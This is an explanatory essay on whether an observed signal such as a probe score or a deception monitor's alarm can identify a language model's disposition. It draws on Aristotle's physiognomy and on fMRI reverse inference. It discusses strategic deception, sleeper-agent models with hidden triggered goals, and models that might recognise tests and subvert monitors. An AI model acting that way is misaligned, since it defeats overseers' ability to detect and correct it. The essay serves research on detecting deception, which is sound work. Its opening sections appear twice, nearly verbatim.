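# Whether one observed signal can identify the disposition that produced it in a neural network

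## Signals, dispositions and what identifying one means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People who supervise a language model usually want to know how it tends to act as well as what it has just written. They have to infer its disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, from a signal. A signal is anything they observe and take as evidence, such as a sentence in the output, a number computed from the network's internal state, or the score of an automatic monitor. This inference can fail because one sign can reliably accompany two different dispositions, a problem Aristotle noticed when he asked how far bodily features reveal character.

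Suppose an assistant looks after a small company's servers. An employee asks whether last night's backup finished, and the assistant replies that it did, although the backup failed at two in the morning. A deception monitor gives the reply a high score and raises an alarm. At least four tendencies could have produced this same false reply. The model may tend to deceive when honesty is costly, and a failed backup reflects badly on whoever was running it. It may tend to stay in an assigned role, and the operator's instructions may set the conversation in a drill where the assistant plays a careless administrator. It may tend to obey instructions to answer wrongly, which someone testing the alarm might have given. Or it may tend to misread long log files, in which case it made an honest mistake.

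Researchers have found this ambiguity in real models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use the term "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They find rival explanations for cases that other researchers might count as deception. One prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. The model lied, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if writing a short story. In another case, they gave a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B, a multiple-choice question about viruses, told it that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's goal,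 which a deceiver would normally hide. They think it more likely that the model was trying to refuse within the one-letter format, though they allow that a weak model might have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress the disclaimer.

### What an observer can measure

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. The network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The vector that a layer produces at one position is called an activation. Activations change with every token, but the weights, which are the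 numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay the same between conversations. When the assistant writes that the backup finished, every layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers for each token, and an observer with access to the network can record them all.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a label off activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained theirs for deception on pairs built from 306 true statements. One member of each pair opened with an instruction describing the model as an honest assistant, the other with an instruction describing it as a deceptive one. Both then contained the same request for a fact and the same true sentence, cut off five words before its end so that it could still finish truthfully or falsely. The researchers used only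 the activations on that unfinished sentence, because the opening instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would have given the label away. Their simplest probe takes the average activation over the deceptive members, μ⁺, and over the honest members, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is θᵀx, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. If activations had only two entries, and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), then θ would be (2, 0). A new activation (2.5, 4) would score 5, and (0.5, 4) would score 1. The second entry does not affect the score because both groups have the same average there. Logistic regression, the other common method, learns a boundary between the two groups and scores an activation by where it lies relative to that boundary.

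Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a probe might score two deceptive replies 9 and 4, and two honest ones 6 and 2. Of the four possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest reply, the probe misranks only the pair scored 4 and 6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed one gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to choose the score at which an operator should be alerted.

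The AUROC also depends on which negative cases are in the test. If the two honest replies are replaced with two lies told in role-play, with scores of 9.5 and 8, the same probe ranks only one pair out of four correctly, an AUROC of 0.25. This matters in practice because *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes raise false alarms on responses that are not deceptive.

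A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to reproduce activations after passing them through a wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. It needs no labels in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) surveys such methods and describes a well-known example.

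## Signals, dispositions and what identifying one means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its supervisors usually want to know its dispositions as well as what it has just written. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. Supervisors have to infer it from a signal, which is anything they observe and take as evidence, such as a sentence in the output, a number computed from the network's internal state, or the score of an automatic monitor. This inference is weak when the same signal reliably accompanies two dispositions, a problem Aristotle noticed when he asked how far bodily features reveal character.

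Suppose an assistant looks after a small company's servers. An employee asks whether last night's backup finished, and the assistant says it did, although the backup failed. A deception monitor gives the reply a high score and raises an alarm. At least four different tendencies could have produced this same false reply. The model may tend to deceive when honesty would put it at a disadvantage, and a failed backup reflects badly on whoever was running it. It may tend to stay in an assigned role, and the operator's instructions may have cast it as a careless administrator in a drill. It may tend to obey instructions to answer wrongly, which someone testing the monitor might have given. Or it may tend to misread long log files, in which case it made an honest mistake.

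Researchers have met this ambiguity in real models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use "strategic deception" only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, and they offer other explanations for behavior that might seem to qualify. One prompt cast Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the President. The model lied, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a short story would, so it may have been writing fiction. Another prompt gave a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B, a multiple-choice question about viruses, stated that the correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting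 the user's goal, which a deceiver would have reason to hide. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was trying to refuse within the one-letter format, though they allow that a weak model might be trying to deceive and failing to suppress the disclaimer.

### What an observer can measure

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors at that token's position and earlier ones, and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The vector that a layer produces at one position is called an activation. Activations change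 with every token, while the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay the same across conversations. When the assistant writes that the backup finished, each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers for every token, and an observer with access to the network can record them all.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a label off activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained theirs for deception on pairs built from 306 true statements. One member of each pair opened with an instruction describing the model as an honest assistant, the other with an instruction describing it as a deceptive one. Both then contained the same request for a fact and the same true sentence, cut off five words before its end so that it could still finish truthfully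 or falsely. The researchers used only the activations on that unfinished sentence, because the opening instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would have given the label away. Their simplest probe takes the average activation over the deceptive members, μ⁺, and over the honest members, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new activation x is θᵀx, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. If activations had two entries and the group averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), θ would be their difference, (2, 0). A new activation (2.5, 4) would score 5, and (0.5, 4) would score 1. The second entry doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. Logistic regression, the other common method, fits a boundary between the groups and scores an activation by where it lies relative to that boundary.

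Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two deceptive replies scores of 9 and 4, and two honest replies scores of 6 and 2. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1 and a perfectly reversed one gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an operator can't use it to choose the score that should trigger an alarm.

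A probe's AUROC also depends on which negative cases are in the test. If the two honest replies are replaced with two lies told in role-play, scoring 9.5 and 8, the same probe ranks one pair in four correctly, an AUROC of 0.25. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes do raise false alarms in practice on responses that are not deceptive.

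A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a small second network that learns to reproduce activations after passing them through a wide middle layer in which nearly every unit must be zero. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It re-encodes a vector of roughly 10,000 numbers in 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original activations, called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Just under half of the units seemed to make sense, and Claude itself interpreted them, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. The labels are also approximate, since the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can activate on other bridges. A feature is labeled "deception"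 because deception came up in the texts that activated it, which is much weaker than evidence that the model was deceiving anyone.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one, and tried strengths from −2 to 2. In the one model they studied, logistic regression gave the better detector of deception, but the difference between the two averages gave the better vector for inducing it. The same pattern held for recognising high-stakes situations, and it reversed for sycophancy, the habit of deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer.

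### Tendencies, moments and concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses salt to illustrate the difference between dispositions and occurrences. "Salt dissolves in water" describes a disposition, which salt has even when dry, while "some salt is dissolving in water" reports an occurrence. Similarly, a model's occurrent state is what it is representing or computing at one moment. According to Chalmers, a network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. If he is right, a probe score or a firing feature is mainly evidence about the model's state at one moment. Inferring a disposition from that state is a further step, which depends on how the model would behave under conditions that do not currently hold.

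The simplest definition of a disposition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. Philosophers have found counterexamples. A glass inside protective packing would not break if someone struck it, yet it still seems fragile, so the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hates styrofoam tore up any dish he heard someone strike. The dish would then mimic a disposition it lacks.

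Both cases have parallels in the backup example. Suppose the model tends to hide failures, but the operator's software prints the log under every answer, and in that setting the model reports failures correctly. The tendency is still present but doesn't show. In the drill, the model writes exactly what a deceiver would write, but the script accounts for it. Some philosophers would dispute this description. Sungho Choi holds that the dish really is disposed to break when struck, as long as the styrofoam hater is nearby. By the same reasoning, the assistant really is disposed to misreport backups while it is in the drill. David Lewis, by contrast, held that dispositions depend on an object's intrinsic properties. An operator need not settle this dispute, but does need to be clear about whether the tendency belongs to the network alone or to the network together with its instructions, because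 retraining changes only the network.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offer another definition, on which an object is disposed to do M when C holds if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. This fits language models fairly well, because it allows for degrees and suits a system that often picks its words partly at random. But there are endlessly many possible cases and no agreed way to weight them, so it is hard to say how the proportion should be measured. Still, if a tendency to deceive when honesty is disadvantageous is a fact about a large range of such situations, then one reply about one backup is a sample of size one.

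A disposition can also show itself in several ways. Fragile glass may crack or shatter, and it may do so when struck, twisted or shaken. Most metaphysicians accept that such "multi-track" dispositions exist. A tendency to deceive could lead a model to make a false statement, leave out something inconvenient, or deliberately do poorly on a test of its abilities. A monitor that responds only to false statements would miss the other two. If it detects nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the tendency is absent, and weaker still if the conditions that would trigger the tendency have never arisen.

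Representing a concept is different from having a tendency or acting on one. A model that summarises a novel about a swindler has to represent deception in some form, and a probe or feature for deception may well respond. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when the complete proposition is known, the model might hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Many philosophers similarly think that a person's stored representation counts as a belief only if it is available for inference and planning in the way beliefs are.

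A model can also have a disposition without a matching signal. A chess program may nearly always bring its queen out early although nothing in it encodes that rule, because the habit emerges from its other strategies. Sycophancy may be similar. Chalmers observes that a model could be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy or even having it. So the absence of an active deception feature while the assistant wrote about the backup would not have ruled out a disposition to deceive.

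### What the alarm would have to establish

When asking about the alarm, the employee might want to know either what this kind of signal tracks in general or which disposition is at work in this case.

Suppose the monitor's developers went back over 1,000 past alarms and found deception behind 700 of them, role-play behind 200, obedience to an instruction behind 70 and plain error behind 30. That would go a long way towards saying what the alarm tracks in general. For the backup it supplies a starting estimate of 70% for deception, which further facts could overturn. If the operator's instructions do set up a drill, the relevant past alarms are the ones from drills, and nearly all of those may have been role-play. It is also possible to settle the case while knowing next to nothing about the monitor: an engineer might find the log truncated at midnight, rerun the request with the full log,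 and get a correct answer every time. (The developers' count is itself generous. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception that such a check would need.)

A signal can also be used for detection, prediction or identification, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. Detection establishes that something is there, for example that this reply differs internally from ordinary replies. Prediction forecasts what will follow. Identification rules out all but one candidate disposition. Many predictors in medicine identify nothing by themselves. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf compares some neural signals found in brain imaging to biomarkers, such as the haemoglobin measure that doctors use for diabetes, which may reflect an effect of a disorder rather than its cause. He argues that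 a neural signature of deception could predict well enough to have evidential value in court without tracking how the brain implements the intention to deceive.

Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", language models that its researchers had deliberately trained to pursue a harmful hidden goal when a trigger appears. The researchers fitted the probes on generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probes predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when the models would act on the hidden goal.

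An AUROC of 0.99 for the sleeper agents is about as good as prediction gets, but it is compatible with at least two dispositions that could be called deception. Smith and colleagues ask whether these models deceive strategically or merely execute a conditioned reflex. They compare a poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, with a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to the garden before. The owner wrongly concludes that the dog needs to go out, but the dog may have no view about what the owner concludes. One way to tell is to see whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting out of habit.

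If the monitor only picks out replies for a person to check, the reason for the false sentence hardly matters. The backup failed either way, so the reply needed checking. The reason matters when the operator has to decide what to do about the model. If the model misread the log, it needs a better way of reading logs, and training it to be more honest would not fix that. If it was playing a part or obeying an instruction, the operator can change the instructions or ignore the alarm, and retraining risks producing a model that refuses to write villains. If it deceives when honesty would put it at a disadvantage, the operator should first restrict what it can do, because retraining may not work as intended. Smith and colleagues contrast this kind of deception with sycophancy, which developers can measure in a model's behaviour and probably train away. A model that deceives strategically and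 recognises when it is being tested might subvert the measurement. They also want evidence that a detector works before anyone takes expensive action based on it, such as pausing a deployment.

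## The argument from signs, in Aristotle and in brain imaging

Aristotle came to the problem while sorting good arguments from bad ones. In *Prior Analytics*, he calls something a sign if another thing regularly comes before, after or along with it. He compares three arguments from signs: a woman has milk, so she is pregnant; a woman is pale, so she is pregnant; and Pittacus, a ruler famous for his wisdom, is good, so wise men are good.

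The argument from milk would hold if every woman who has milk were pregnant, but women also have milk after giving birth. The argument about Pittacus is a generalisation from one man. The argument from paleness fails even if all pregnant women are pale and this woman is pale, because people also turn pale for other reasons. An observer would make the same mistake in the backup example by reasoning that deceptive replies set off the monitor, this reply set it off, and so this reply was deceptive. To infer a disposition from a sign, an observer needs to know that whatever has the sign has the disposition. Studying deceptive replies alone can establish only the converse, that whatever has the disposition has the sign.

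### From the lion to courage

At the end of the chapter, Aristotle says it is possible to read character from bodily features if we grant three assumptions. The first is that natural affections, meaning passions and desires, change the body and the soul together. Learning music might change a man's soul, but Aristotle doesn't count that change as a natural affection. The second assumption is that each affection has exactly one bodily sign, and the third is that we can say which affection and which sign are proper to each kind of animal. He uses "proper" loosely, so courage is proper to lions because all lions have it, even though some men and some other animals have it too.

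The inference starts from the premises that all lions are brave and that courage changes the body as well as the soul. Lions must therefore have some bodily sign of courage. Suppose that sign is large extremities, and suppose courage is the only affection that belongs to the whole kind, so the sign can't indicate anything else. Since courage has just one sign, it has the same sign wherever it occurs, and so a man with large extremities is brave.

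Suppose that lions are generous as well as brave, and that they have two distinctive signs, large extremities and tawny hair. Aristotle doesn't name the second sign, so tawny hair is only an example. Large extremities could be the sign of courage and tawny hair the sign of generosity, or the other way round. Examining more lions won't settle which, because every lion has both affections and both signs.

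Aristotle answers by looking at another kind of animal, in which some members have one affection without the other. Suppose a man is brave but not generous, and he has large extremities but not tawny hair. Large extremities can't be the sign of generosity, because he isn't generous, and tawny hair can't be the sign of courage, because he lacks it. That leaves large extremities as the sign of courage, in lions as well as in men, and tawny hair as the sign of generosity. This man is a dissociating case, meaning that one candidate is present and the other absent.

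Aristotle finally states two conditions that the inference must meet to be valid, using large extremities as a sign of courage in lions. First, the sign and the trait must be convertible, meaning that everything with large extremities is brave and everything brave has large extremities. This supplies the generalisation that was missing from the argument about paleness. Second, lions must not be the only animals with large extremities, because otherwise the sign could not be used to infer anything about a man.

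### What happens without the assumptions

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that each affection has one sign, which Aristotle simply adopts as a hypothesis. Without it, the brave but ungenerous man proves much less, though his large extremities still can't be a sign of generosity alone. Perhaps either affection is enough to produce them, in which case a generous coward would have them too, and an observer would have to find one to check. Or perhaps a sign appears only when both affections are present, so the brave but ungenerous man will have neither sign, even though courage contributes to both. Courage might also enlarge the extremities in men but colour the hair in lions. What we learned from the man would then apply to men but not to lions, and the same problem could arise when a monitor is calibrated on one model and used on another.

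Suppose instead that every brave animal is generous and every generous animal is brave. Observation then cannot settle which sign belongs to which affection. Prediction still works, because anyone who sees large extremities can safely infer both courage and generosity. A wrong guess about the signs matters only when a brave but ungenerous animal appears, and by then people may have relied on that guess for years. Developers are in the same position when they train a probe on examples where two labels always agree.

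The method also requires knowing that the man is brave and ungenerous without relying on the signs in question. With people, we can learn this by watching how they behave in battle and what they do with their money. It is harder with language models because confidently labelled examples of deception are scarce, as Smith and colleagues describe.

### Comparing all the brave animals

A more systematic version appears in the *Physiognomonics*, two treatises from around the third century BCE attributed to Aristotle and excerpted in Harland's *Mediterranean peoples* (2024). The first treatise objects to reading character from facial expressions alone, because it holds that brave men and disrespectful men look alike despite having very different characters. A morose man may also look cheerful on an enjoyable day, so his face is evidence of his mood but misleading about his temperament. A model's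 occurrent state can differ from its dispositions in the same way.

He also objects to studying the animals one at a time. Most features belong to several kinds, and a man who has a feature that lions share with deer resembles a deer as much as a lion. Features found only in lions are no better as signs, because lions may have no mental trait that is theirs alone, and many other animals are brave. He recommends collecting all the brave animals and looking for features that they all have and all other animals lack. The sample should be as large as possible, and its members should have no mental trait in common except courage.

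Aristotle's use of the brave but ungenerous man generalises to a method for eliminating rival explanations of a sign. If lions are brave and generous while wild boars are brave and stingy, a coarse coat found on both can't be a sign of generosity alone. But if lions and boars are both bad-tempered, the coat might be a sign of bad temper, and the observer needs a placid brave animal to exclude that. Excluding each rival trait requires at least one brave animal that lacks it. Nobody can check that brave animals have nothing else in common, because there is no complete list of traits, so the method eliminates only the rivals that someone has thought of.

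The treatises follow this advice unevenly. One argues that coarse hair is a sign of courage, and it at least surveys several kinds of animal, including coarse-haired lions and boars, soft-haired deer, hares and sheep, and birds. It then extends the claim to northern and southern peoples. Passages like this lead Harland to treat these texts as evidence of how ancient writers racialised character. The other treatise cites the lion both for boldness, which goes with hair that curls gently at the end, and for a liberal disposition, which goes with a ridge of hair on the upper forehead. Aristotle found almost exactly this kind of animal hard to interpret.

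### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began to infer mental processes from brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, so researchers can give people a task in the scanner and see which regions become more active. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), describes an "epidemic" of reasoning in the other direction, which he calls reverse inference. Researchers see that a region is active during a new task and conclude that the task uses a particular mental process, because earlier studies found the same region active when people used that process.

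One group scanned people who could punish others for cheating in an economic game, found activity in a brain region called the striatum, and inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another found more activity in the striatum of rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. These arguments have the same form as the argument from paleness, an error logicians call affirming the consequent. As Poldrack points out, the inference would be valid if the region were active when, and only when, the mental process was engaged. This is Aristotle's condition of convertibility, and few if any brain regions come close to meeting it.

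Poldrack doesn't conclude that the inference is worthless. He treats it as a matter of probability. Write C for the mental process and S for the activation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the process once the activation is known:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. The rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after seeing the activation equal the odds before it multiplied by P(S | C) / P(S | not C). This ratio is the region's selectivity, or how much more often the region is active when the process is engaged than otherwise.

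Poldrack estimated this multiplier for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He used the BrainMap database, which held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language, or 19%, and in 199 of the other 2,353, or 8.5%. The multiplier is about 2.3. If someone thought a task was 50% likely to involve language, seeing the region active should raise that to 69%. By a convention that Poldrack attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a multiplier between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

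The prior matters a lot. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and if 27% is the prior, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of a language task only to 45%. The task would still be slightly more likely to have concerned something else. Inactivity is even weaker evidence, because the region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons. It would lower a 50% prior to 47%.

Selectivity also depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the region. A cube 4 mm wide at the same location gave a multiplier of 4.5, and one 40 mm wide gave 1.7. The figures are also only as reliable as the categories in the database. BrainMap classified each experiment in broad terms like "language" or "memory", and Poldrack doubts that terms this coarse correspond to how the mind is organised.

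*Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* (2011) returns to selectivity, and his slides under the same title quote a 2007 claim about American voters. The claim was that people who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust when they saw his picture, and the evidence was increased activity in a brain region called the insula. The insula is among the regions most often active in imaging studies, so its activity is poor evidence for disgust or any other particular state.

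More data doesn't necessarily end such arguments. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, which uses text mining to combine the results of many papers and lets anyone estimate how strongly activity at a location points to a term. Lieberman and Eisenberger later used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* that nothing in Neurosynth supported their main conclusions. One problem is that the system's text analysis misses fine distinctions, such as those between kinds of memory, and a signal can look selective only relative to the alternatives that the data distinguish.

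### Everything else, or one named rival

Selectivity compares a process with everything else that might have been going on. *Abductive reasoning in cognitive neuroscience* (Calzavarini and Cevolani, 2022) surveys replies to Poldrack and describes a proposal by the philosopher Edouard Machery to drop the prior and compare hypotheses by likelihood alone. A researcher choosing between two named processes would ask how many times more probable the activation is under one than under the other. This likelihood ratio can differ greatly from selectivity.

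Suppose a deception monitor fires on 60% of deceptive replies, 60% of lies told in role-play and 2% of ordinary honest replies. Among 1,000 non-deceptive replies, made up of 50 role-play lies and 950 ordinary honest replies, it would fire on 30 of the lies and 19 of the honest replies, or 4.9% in total. The monitor is about 12 times as likely to fire on a deceptive reply as on a non-deceptive one, which counts as strong evidence by Jeffreys's convention. But the likelihood ratio between deception and role-play is 1, so the alarm doesn't help an operator decide which of the two produced a reply.

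Conversely, a monitor that fired on 90% of deceptive replies, 90% of ordinary replies and 9% of role-play lies would be useless for screening. It would still help distinguish deception from role-play, because it would be ten times as likely to fire on a deceptive reply as on a role-play lie.

Machery's version suits the operator who is comparing two explanations, and it avoids an argument about priors that may have no good answer. But its conclusion is only comparative. If the signal is ten times as likely under deception as under role-play, the operator still doesn't know how probable deception is, and the model may simply have misread the log. An operator deciding whether to take the assistant offline probably needs at least a rough prior.

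Neither version protects against an explanation that nobody has listed. Calzavarini and Cevolani connect this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". They distinguish a strong form of reverse inference, which gives a reason to accept a hypothesis, from a weak form, which only picks out a hypothesis worth testing. The objections apply mainly to the strong form.

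### A thousand transcripts

An invented example can separate what a signal tracks in general from what it reveals about one case. A developer has 1,000 transcripts and knows from independent evidence which of two dispositions, A or B, each one shows. The signal fires on 90% of the transcripts that show A and on 5% of the rest.

| Dispositions shown | Transcripts | Signal fires |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 72 |
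| A only | 20 | 18 |
| B only | 20 | 1 |
| Neither | 880 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Of the 135 transcripts on which the signal fires, 90 show A, so observing the signal raises the probability of A from 10% to 67%. But 73 of the 135 show B, and the probability of B rises from 10% to 54%, although B has no effect on the signal.

Someone who believed this signal detected B could publish respectable results. It fires on 73% of the transcripts with B and 7% of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is above 10, and its AUROC for B is 0.83 (counting ties as half). It performs this well only because A and B usually occur together. Among the transcripts that show A, 80% also show B whether or not the signal fires, so once the developer knows that A is present, the signal gives no further information about B.

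Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the signal tracks A or B, and its error rates would be the same either way. Under both hypotheses, the signal should fire on about 72 of the 80 transcripts that show both dispositions and about 44 of the 880 that show neither. These 960 of the 1,000 transcripts therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses, and adding more like them wouldn't help. The other 40 show only one disposition. The 20 that show only A settle the question, because the signal should fire on about 18 of them if it tracks A and about 1 if it tracks B.

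These 20 A-only transcripts correspond to Aristotle's brave but ungenerous man. Aristotle needed only one such man because he allowed no exceptions. Here, a single A-only transcript on which the signal fires favours A over B by 18 to 1, which is strong evidence but not proof. The 20 B-only transcripts test whether either disposition is enough to produce the signal. If so, it should fire on about 18 transcripts in each group. If it is a signal for A alone, it should fire on about 18 of the A-only transcripts but only about 1 of the B-only ones.

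One firing still doesn't identify the disposition in a given transcript. A third of firings come from transcripts without A, and more than half come from transcripts with both dispositions, where the signal doesn't show whether A or B explains what the model did. Other facts about the case can matter just as much as the signal. The probability of A rises from 67% to 99% if the developer learns that B is present, and falls to 29% if B is absent. The signal works the same way in both situations, but A is common among transcripts with B and rare among the others.

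### Decodable information and used information

Some researchers hoped to improve on reverse inference by using patterns of activity across many small blocks of the brain, called voxels, instead of a region's overall activity. They trained a classifier, or decoder, to identify from the pattern which task a person was doing or which picture they were looking at. A linear decoder is the same kind of tool as a probe used on a neural network.

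Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue that decoding solves the problem. A researcher who wants to know which of two processes a task involves no longer has to borrow evidence from studies of other tasks, because the decoder learns the difference between the two patterns within a single experiment. Weiskopf thinks they rely on the doubtful principle that if a decoder can distinguish two tasks, the tasks involve different cognitive processes. If the tasks require different hand movements, for example, a decoder may tell them apart by motor cortex activity unrelated to the processes under study.

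One of Weiskopf's examples is an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who asked people to choose freely between adding and subtracting numbers. Four seconds before the participants were aware of their decision, a decoder could predict it with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers took this as evidence of an unconscious intention. The decoder may have detected one, but a passing inclination towards addition that the participants could still have overruled would presumably also allow a prediction slightly better than chance.

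Many such studies assume that if a decoder can extract information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. The best argument for it is that a linear decoder only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as a neuron does, so the brain should be able to read whatever the decoder can. Researchers distrust more powerful nonlinear decoders because these might extract information the brain cannot use.

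Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are themselves "greedy", in that they exploit any difference that separates the conditions. Their clearest evidence comes from visual motion. Most cells in the brain area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study the decoder was right 86% of the time with V1 and only 65% with V5/MT+, the reverse of what we would expect if decoding were a good guide to representation. A response bias that occurs in V1 but not in V5/MT+ seems to explain the difference.

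Failure to decode is just as hard to interpret. Single-neuron recordings in macaques show that certain brain areas strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode it from fMRI data from the same areas.

A decoder's weights also don't reveal where the information is. If one voxel's reading is the signal plus scanner drift, and another's is the same drift alone, a decoder can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second reading from the first. It therefore gives both voxels weights of equal size, though the second contains nothing about the task. Haufe and colleagues constructed a case in which a region with no task information gets twice the weight of the informative one. Critics have answered that this happens only when the signal is weak relative to the noise, but Weiskopf observes that researchers often don't know how strong the signal is.

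Decoding can succeed even when researchers assume the wrong code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulated brain that stored numbers in binary. The researchers could still decode the numbers from features of their decimal form, because the two systems map onto each other in a regular way. Someone who saw only the successful decoding might conclude that the simulated brain stored numbers in decimal.

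One remedy is to check whether the decoded information predicts what the person does. Williams and colleagues had people judge shapes, and could decode the category of shape from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. But only decoding from the later area depended on whether the person answered correctly, which suggests that only the information there guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues count this as evidence but don't think it is enough. A region may carry information that correlates reliably with the information behind the behaviour, but in a format that later stages can't use until something transforms it. For example, the cells that carry signals out of the eye already contain all the information the visual system can use, but most of the processing needed for sight happens later.

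Part of the disagreement is about what "represented" means. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, who developed some of these methods, define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of neural activities can read it out. By that definition, successful linear decoding is close to proof of representation. But it doesn't establish that any other part of the brain reads out the property, which someone would need to know to explain behaviour.

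An observer of a language model has exact activations to work with, whereas voxels are blurred measurements of many thousands of neurons. The argument from simple readout may also be stronger for language models, because their layers do take weighted sums of the activations they receive. But a probe, like any other linear classifier, uses any information that helps it separate the classes, whether or not the model uses that information. The argument shows only that later layers could use what the probe finds. Testing whether they do requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

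## What a model's outputs leave undecided about its aims

Most people who depend on a language model can see only its outputs, not its activations. The outputs are what it writes and, when it can run commands, what it does. People would like to use them to infer the model's aim, which is whatever its choices tend to promote. An aim is a disposition because it shapes choices in many situations, including ones that haven't come up yet. Suppose an assistant that looks after backups has reported every failure so far. Its record would be the same whether it aims to get backups repaired or to report the truth whatever happens next.

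### Many rewards behind the same choices

Reinforcement learning gives the clearest version of the problem. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. It learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the policy to the reward function that the agent is maximising.

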